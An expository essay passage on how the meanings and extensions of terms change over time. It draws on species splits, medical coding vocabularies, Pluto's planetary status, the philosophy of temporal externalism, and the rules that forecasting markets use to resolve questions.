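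The deer mouse *Peromyscus maniculatus* is their clearest example of a name whose extension has changed. The 2024 Catalogue of Life, a general list of species, treats it as one widespread species. The Mammal Diversity Database, version 2.0, divides the same animals into four species and uses the name *P. maniculatus* only for those in the eastern United States. The mice around the Four Corners, where Arizona, Colorado, New Mexico and Utah meet, are now *P. sonoriensis*.

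The answer to "Does *Peromyscus maniculatus* live around the Four Corners?" is therefore yes according to the Catalogue of Life and no according to the Mammal Diversity Database. This matters to doctors because the region had a major outbreak of hantavirus disease in the 1990s, and *P. maniculatus* is often described as the virus's main host. At the end of 2025, the biodiversity database GBIF held 316,249 records under that name.

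Let $O$ be the old group and $N$ the new one, so that $N \subset O$. A claim about every member of $O$ also holds for every member of $N$. But a claim that some members of $O$ carry a virus doesn't show that any members of $N$ do, because the infected mice may all belong to the other three species. Claims about some members transfer safely only from $N$ to $O$.

Rees and colleagues used the program to compare the mammals in the two checklists, which took under 30 seconds. Of the 6,129 relations they found between species that shared at least some members, 5,175 were matches and 954 were not. They did not measure the program's accuracy on this comparison, and the program can miss a split. If the species that was split off has a name newer than the older checklist, that checklist contains no synonym for it and so provides no specimen to compare. The old name may then appear to have the same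 meaning in both checklists.

### Changes of label, intension and extension

Wang, Schlobach and Klein (2011), in *Concept drift and how to identify it*, distinguish three ways in which a concept in a formal vocabulary can change. Their main example is the European Union:

- Its label changed from "European Community" to "European Union".
- Its intension changed as an economic community became a political union.
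- The extension of "EU country" grew from 25 members in 2006 to 27 in 2007.

They also offer two ways of describing a change. In the first, a single concept persists while its features vary. In the second, a concept exists only at one moment, and the task is to find the most similar concept at the next. The second approach can show a concept splitting, because its old label may best match one later concept while its old members best match another. For example, the label *P. maniculatus* now applies to the eastern species, but many of its old members are classified under other species.

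A change of extension alone is poor evidence that a meaning has changed. When Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in 2007, the extension of "EU country" changed but its meaning did not. *On the Semantics of Concept Drift* therefore reserves "concept drift" for changes of intension. That seems the better use of the term, although a database still has to record new members.

### When the code stays and the meaning changes

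Not every organisation follows Cimino's rule. OMIM, a catalogue of human genes and genetic diseases, keeps its codes but may substantially change what they describe. *Disease Ontology* gives the example of OMIM:168600, which changed from "Parkinson Disease" to "Parkinson Disease, Late-Onset". Someone who looks up the code from an old patient record in the current catalogue could conclude that a patient with early-onset disease had the late-onset form.

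Smaller edits can also affect results. In July 2026 SNOMED CT's editors added to the formal definitions of eight concepts without changing their codes. Such edits can move a concept within the hierarchy, and researchers often select patients by searching for every code below a given concept. In *Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation*, Ostropolets, Korsik and colleagues (2026) report that researchers get different sets of codes from different versions because the hierarchy changes.

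Citing the edition along with the code solves this problem if people can still obtain that edition. In 2023, when Ostropolets and colleagues surveyed users of a shared collection of medical vocabularies, users could download only its current version. Researchers working with British prescriptions had the older files they needed. The health service does not update old prescription records when drug codes change, so, as *Harmonizing UK primary care prescription records for research* explains, the researchers combined the releases from 2014 to 2024. They recorded the first and last release that included each code.

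### When people use a code in their own way

One of the eight concepts edited in July 2026 was 703421000, "Temperature". Ostropolets and colleagues found about 1.3 billion records under this code in two databases, and they list it among the codes that hospitals use for body temperature. Neither the code nor its name specifies body temperature, so a reader can't tell from them what was measured. Nine databases instead used a code called "Body temperature", and three had one for "Oral temperature". A search for any single code will therefore miss most of the databases.

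Translating between vocabularies can make a record more specific than its author intended. In the same shared collection, translation turned a code for unspecified juvenile rheumatoid arthritis into a concept for the type that affects many joints, although the doctor hadn't specified a type. An unchanging definition can't prevent this, because the error lies in how people apply the code.

### Old records without a single successor

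Splits are the hardest case, because the old record may not contain enough information to choose a successor. Suppose 1,000 patients have a retired code that could mean either of two diseases, and 700 of them had the first. A program that assigns every record to the likelier disease will count 1,000 cases of the first and none of the second. It would do better to record each patient as having "one or the other". A comparability ratio like those for causes of death could correct the totals, but not the individual records.

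Other details can sometimes help. Where a deer mouse was caught often shows which of the four new species it belongs to, because the species live in different regions. A stored blood sample might show which virus a patient diagnosed with non-A, non-B hepatitis had.

Some people now want language models to help maintain these vocabularies. SkillsMP, a site that shares instructions for AI agents, has a set for editing the Gene Ontology. Under these instructions, the agent should move useful information from a retired term to its successors and use judgement when a term was ambiguous. A capable model could probably draft such links well, and could compare a term's definition with thousands of records that use it. But if a record from 1980 contains only "non-A-non-B hepatitis", changing it to "hepatitis C" would be a guess, however well the model can define both terms.

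## Should today's answer allow for future changes in its terms?

A doctor who wrote "non-A-non-B hepatitis" in 1980 could not know what later doctors would do with the term. Anyone who asks a question today about 2035 faces the same difficulty. "Will the Solar System have nine planets in 2035?" may be about planets in today's sense of the word, in which case the answer depends only on astronomical facts. Or it may be about whether someone who says "The Solar System has nine planets" in 2035, using "planet" as people use it then, will be saying something true.

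### Nine planets in 2035

The answer to the second question depends on which meanings a sentence $y$ might have by then:

$$P(\text{people in 2035 are right to say } y) = \sum_m P(m \text{ is in force in 2035})\; P(y \text{ is true under } m)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the International Astronomical Union (IAU) has a 10% chance of changing its definition of "planet" by 2035, and that there is a 5% chance that one undiscovered planet orbits beyond Neptune.

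| Official meaning of "planet" in 2035 | Chance that it is in force | Chance that "nine" is true under it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2006 definition | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Any round body that orbits the Sun | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| The 2006 definition, with Pluto as a named exception | 4% | 95% | 3.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 8.3% |

The answer is 5% under today's meaning and 8.3% under the 2035 meaning. The difference is small because most ways of readmitting Pluto would not bring the total back to nine. Counting round bodies, for example, would also add Ceres and Eris. For "Pluto is a planet", the answer is 0% under today's official meaning and 10% under the 2035 meaning, because both new definitions include Pluto.

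That 10% is not evidence about Pluto. If the IAU put a new definition on its agenda and the chance of readmission rose to 50%, the chance that people in 2035 will be right to say "Pluto is a planet" would rise to 50% as well. The probability that Pluto has glaciers, or that it shares its orbit with other bodies, would stay the same. (A vote could be indirect evidence if a discovery had prompted it, as the discovery of Eris did in 2006.)

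The formula must also specify a community, because different groups may use the same word differently at the same time. Philip Metzger told National Geographic that Pluto "never stopped being a planet", since the classification that matters is the one scientists find useful. *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status* (Cooper, 2026) quotes the planetary astronomer Paul Byrne, who already counts Pluto, Ceres, Eris and several others as planets and accepts that the debate is partly about words. As Metzger and Byrne use the word, "Pluto is a planet" is already true without a vote.

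The Scientist AI Predictor could treat the two questions as separate statements, one about planets and one about a sentence. Bengio and colleagues require the same causal mechanisms to govern past and future, so the Predictor could use the 2006 vote to estimate the chance of another redefinition, though it would have few past votes to learn from.

### Can later usage settle what a word means now?

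The calculation assumes that "planet" already has a definite meaning today. Temporal externalists hold that the meanings of some words are not yet settled, and that later usage can partly determine what earlier speakers meant.

*Words and Truth* (Ebbs, 2004) quotes the best-known example, which comes from a 1982 paper by Mark Wilson. The people of a remote island have a word "bird" and have never seen an aeroplane. If they watch an American bomber come down, they call it a great silver bird, and from then on "bird" covers flying machines. If instead the bomber crashes unseen and they find it in the jungle six months later, they call it a great silver house, and aeroplanes never count as birds.

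*We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman, 1999) gives the example of Edwin, an islander who uses the word "ave". Edwin believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. If the first plane he sees is in the air, he calls it an ave and later gives up the belief that all aves are alive. If the first plane he sees is on the ground, he decides it is not an ave, and when it takes off he gives up the belief that only aves can fly. In both cases he thinks he has learned something about aves, not that he has changed the word's meaning.

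Jackman also gives an example from zoology. Around 1820, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a type of zebra in Kenya, and a few years later "Chapman's zebra" for a different-looking type in what is now Zimbabwe. They then discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and shade into each other. Had they explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have applied "Grant's zebra" to the whole species. The Kenyan animals have striped feet and those in Zimbabwe do not, so "Grant's zebra has striped feet", said in 1820, is true given what happened, but would have been false if the name had come to cover the whole species.

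Jackman addresses people who already accept that facts unknown to a speaker can help fix what the speaker means. Kripke and Putnam held that these facts include a word's history, and the philosopher Tyler Burge held that they include facts about the speaker's community. Jackman argues that people who use a word join a practice that extends through time, and that it would be arbitrary to end that practice at the moment they speak. This does not require later events to cause earlier ones. Someone who said in 1995 that Bill Clinton would win re-election was right because of what happened in 1996, but the election did not cause the remark.

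Later speakers can settle what a word meant earlier only if they resolve conflicts in its earlier use while keeping enough of the earlier speakers' firmly held beliefs and applications of the word. There must also be no alternative that would keep significantly more of them. For example, "girl" once applied to boys too. Its later narrowing did not meet these conditions, so people who had called boys "girls" were not mistaken.

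If Jackman is right, the two questions about the future become one question for unsettled words. Suppose someone asks, before any plane arrives, whether all aves lay eggs, and there is a 70% chance that Edwin will first see a plane in the air. A temporal externalist should answer 30%, the chance that "ave" will turn out to have meant "bird". On Hartry Field's account of partial reference, "All aves lay eggs" is still neither true nor false, and 30% is only a forecast of what the word will come to mean. Jackman grants that there may be no conclusive reason to prefer either account.

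For "planet", temporal externalism matters more to old answers than to today's. Ball (2024) argues in *Definition and Dispute* that people who settle a dispute over a definition usually determine what the word meant all along. If the 2006 vote did that, textbooks from 1990 were wrong to call Pluto a planet. But the belief that Pluto was a planet was among people's firmest beliefs about planets, so the vote looks more like a change in meaning. Today's official definition clearly excludes Pluto, so a vote to readmit it would probably be a change in meaning even by Jackman's test.

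### Would anyone defer to future usage?

The philosopher Jessica Brown objected to temporal externalism in 2000 on the grounds that people do not treat future usage as relevant to what they say now. She imagined linguists in 1820 with a well-supported theory predicting that "Grant's zebra" would come to cover several types of zebra. If temporal externalism is correct, their prediction is strong evidence against "Grant's zebra has striped feet". Zoologists would surely reply that the linguists had predicted a change of meaning and said nothing about zebras' feet.

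*Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* (Jackman 2005) answers by separating pragmatic changes from epistemic ones. Pragmatic changes, such as the brand name "Zipper" becoming a general word because the brand was so successful, give no reason to think that earlier speakers had false beliefs. Epistemic changes come from new evidence or conflicts among existing beliefs. For example, if Jackman learned that scientists would stop calling some substance a protein within three years, he would suspect that it is not a protein now. Linguists' theories mostly predict pragmatic changes, while temporal externalism applies only to epistemic ones.

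This answers the example about linguists, but not the one about zebras. In the protein case, future scientists have presumably learned something about the substance, and their evidence is a reason to defer to them. But the two histories of "Grant's zebra" could end with zoologists knowing the same facts about zebras, having only explored Africa in a different order. That order seems irrelevant to whether a claim made in 1820 was true. Jackman replies that either outcome improves on the unstable usage of 1820, and he thinks this is reason enough to defer to whichever one occurs.

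His distinction is useful in Pluto's case whether or not temporal externalism is true. If people restored Pluto's status as a planet out of nostalgia, which the astronomer Mike Brown expects would be the reason for any reversal, the change would be pragmatic and would not show that today's "no" was a mistake.

### Gold on two Earths

Ebbs reaches a different conclusion from a similar case. Platinum, like gold, dissolves in aqua regia, a mixture of acids that chemists used to test for gold. Ebbs imagines a Twin Earth exactly like ours until 1650, when people there find large deposits of platinum in South Africa, call it "gold" and make coins from it. Their chemists later conclude that there are two kinds of gold, the elements with atomic numbers 78 and 79.

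In 1649 John Locke and his twin each point to hills that contain platinum but no gold and say there are huge deposits of gold there. People on Earth now say that Locke was wrong, while people on Twin Earth say that his twin was right. Nothing either man had done by 1649 distinguishes him from the other. Asking what they would have said with better evidence does not help, because their answers would depend on the order in which they received it.

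Ebbs (2004), in *Words and Truth in Practice*, concludes that speakers should trust their everyday judgement that an old word is the same as their own, unless they have a particular reason not to. On this view, Locke and his twin were already using different words in 1649, although nobody could have known it. But Ebbs denies that later usage made the words different. He argues that one cannot consult later usage without first deciding which later utterances contain the same word, that many futures are possible at any moment, and that future speakers can be wrong about their own words.

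Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, replies that future usage can help fix a meaning without being infallible. A good interpretation makes as much of what people say true as possible, but some of what they say at any date may still be false. He answers the point about many possible futures by arguing that speakers' belief in definite meanings is partly a commitment, like a promise to buy milk on the way home. They commit to settling unclear cases as they arise, as judges do when a law does not cover a case.

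Ebbs's advice is easier to follow for "gold" than for "planet". Yokoyama largely defends him in *On Ebbs's Idea of Sameness of Extension across Time*, but notes that it is unclear what counts as common sense on a disputed point. Some readers of a 1990 textbook will think it was wrong about Pluto, and others will think it used "planet" differently. Neither Ebbs nor Jackman gives Locke a way to find out in 1649 which future he is in.

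### Rules for settling forecasts

Forecasting sites have to say in advance how they will settle a question, and their rules often determine which meaning applies. If a rule names only a source, such as "according to the IAU", the site applies whatever definition that source uses on the closing date. Specifying a version, such as "by the definition adopted on 24 August 2006", keeps today's meaning.

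Suppose a question written in 2024 had asked whether, at the end of 2025, the World Bank's estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 would be below 750 million. If the question named only the Bank as its source, the answer would be no, because the Bank's new poverty line raised the estimate to 838 million. If it also specified the old line of $2.15 and the old price data, the answer would probably be yes, because the last estimate on that basis was 713 million.

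Rules can also include a fallback. Manifold's *Planet 9 named 'Hades' upon discovery?* accepts a name recognised by the IAU "or an equivalent authoritative body", and resolves to no if nobody has found the planet by the closing date. The discovery may take a while. In Metaculus' *Will Planet Nine be found in 2016?*, the collective forecast of 127 people was a 29% chance of discovery that year, but the planet was not found.

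Another approach is to ask whether a term will be redefined. Metaculus' *Will the IAU rework its definition of planetary status* (2019) had a deadline of the start of 2025. The forecasters' final estimate was 0.1%, and the question resolved to no. Polymarket's *Pluto reclassified as a planet by June 30*, a betting market from 2026, accepted statements from either the IAU or Donald Trump. Under the rules copied in *Pluto reclassified as a planet by June 30?*, an executive order would count but a hint that Pluto's status might be reconsidered would not. "Yes" traded at about 4 cents on the dollar at one point. That price reflected the chance that the IAU or the president would make a qualifying statement by the deadline, not the probability that Pluto has cleared its orbit.

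A named source does not help if the source has no settled definition. In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. The rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting. Zelenskyy had worn mostly military-style clothes since 2022, but on 24 June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket, collared shirt and trousers, and several news outlets called the outfit a suit. Traders had bet well over $100 million. Holders of a cryptocurrency token, who vote on disputed outcomes, decided on "No". Everyone could see what he had worn, so the outcome depended on what counted as a suit. Like the clarity test, a few borderline examples written into the rules could have exposed the problem before anyone placed a bet.

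### Meanings that nobody can state yet

The formula for 2035 sums over possible meanings, but we can't list meanings that depend on concepts no one has yet. Ebbs points out that no one in 1649 could have formulated the idea of two samples having the same atomic number. Locke therefore could not have assigned one probability to "gold" coming to mean "element 79" and another to it coming to mean "element 78 or 79".

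A forecaster can reserve some probability for unknown meanings. In the 2035 example, suppose the chance that the 2006 definition survives is 85% instead of 90%, and the 5-point difference goes to definitions that nobody has yet proposed. The known meanings then contribute about 8%, and the unknown ones add between 0 and 5 points, so the answer lies between 8% and 13%. It is probably near the lower end, because earlier meanings of "planet" gave totals of seven, eleven, nine and eight, and there is no special reason to expect a new one to give nine.

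A speaker can also refer to a meaning without knowing what it is, as in "the definition of 'planet' that the IAU has in force in 2035". A system can estimate the chance that this definition will differ from today's, but the description alone is not enough to work out whether a particular body will meet it.

Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor's language to be rich enough to express every known scientific model. It may also express many future concepts, if they can be described in today's vocabulary. But the prior strongly favours short descriptions, so a theory that needs a long explanation in today's words would start with a very low probability, and the Explainer might never generate the statements needed to consider it.

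If a system worked out a new concept and the evidence for it, it would no longer need to forecast the change. Jackman makes this point about people, who usually change their own usage as soon as they see the reason to. His example is a hypothetical discovery that sloths, despite their fur, are cold-blooded and lay eggs. A zoologist with that evidence could answer "no" to "Are sloths mammals?" without waiting for other biologists to stop calling them mammals.
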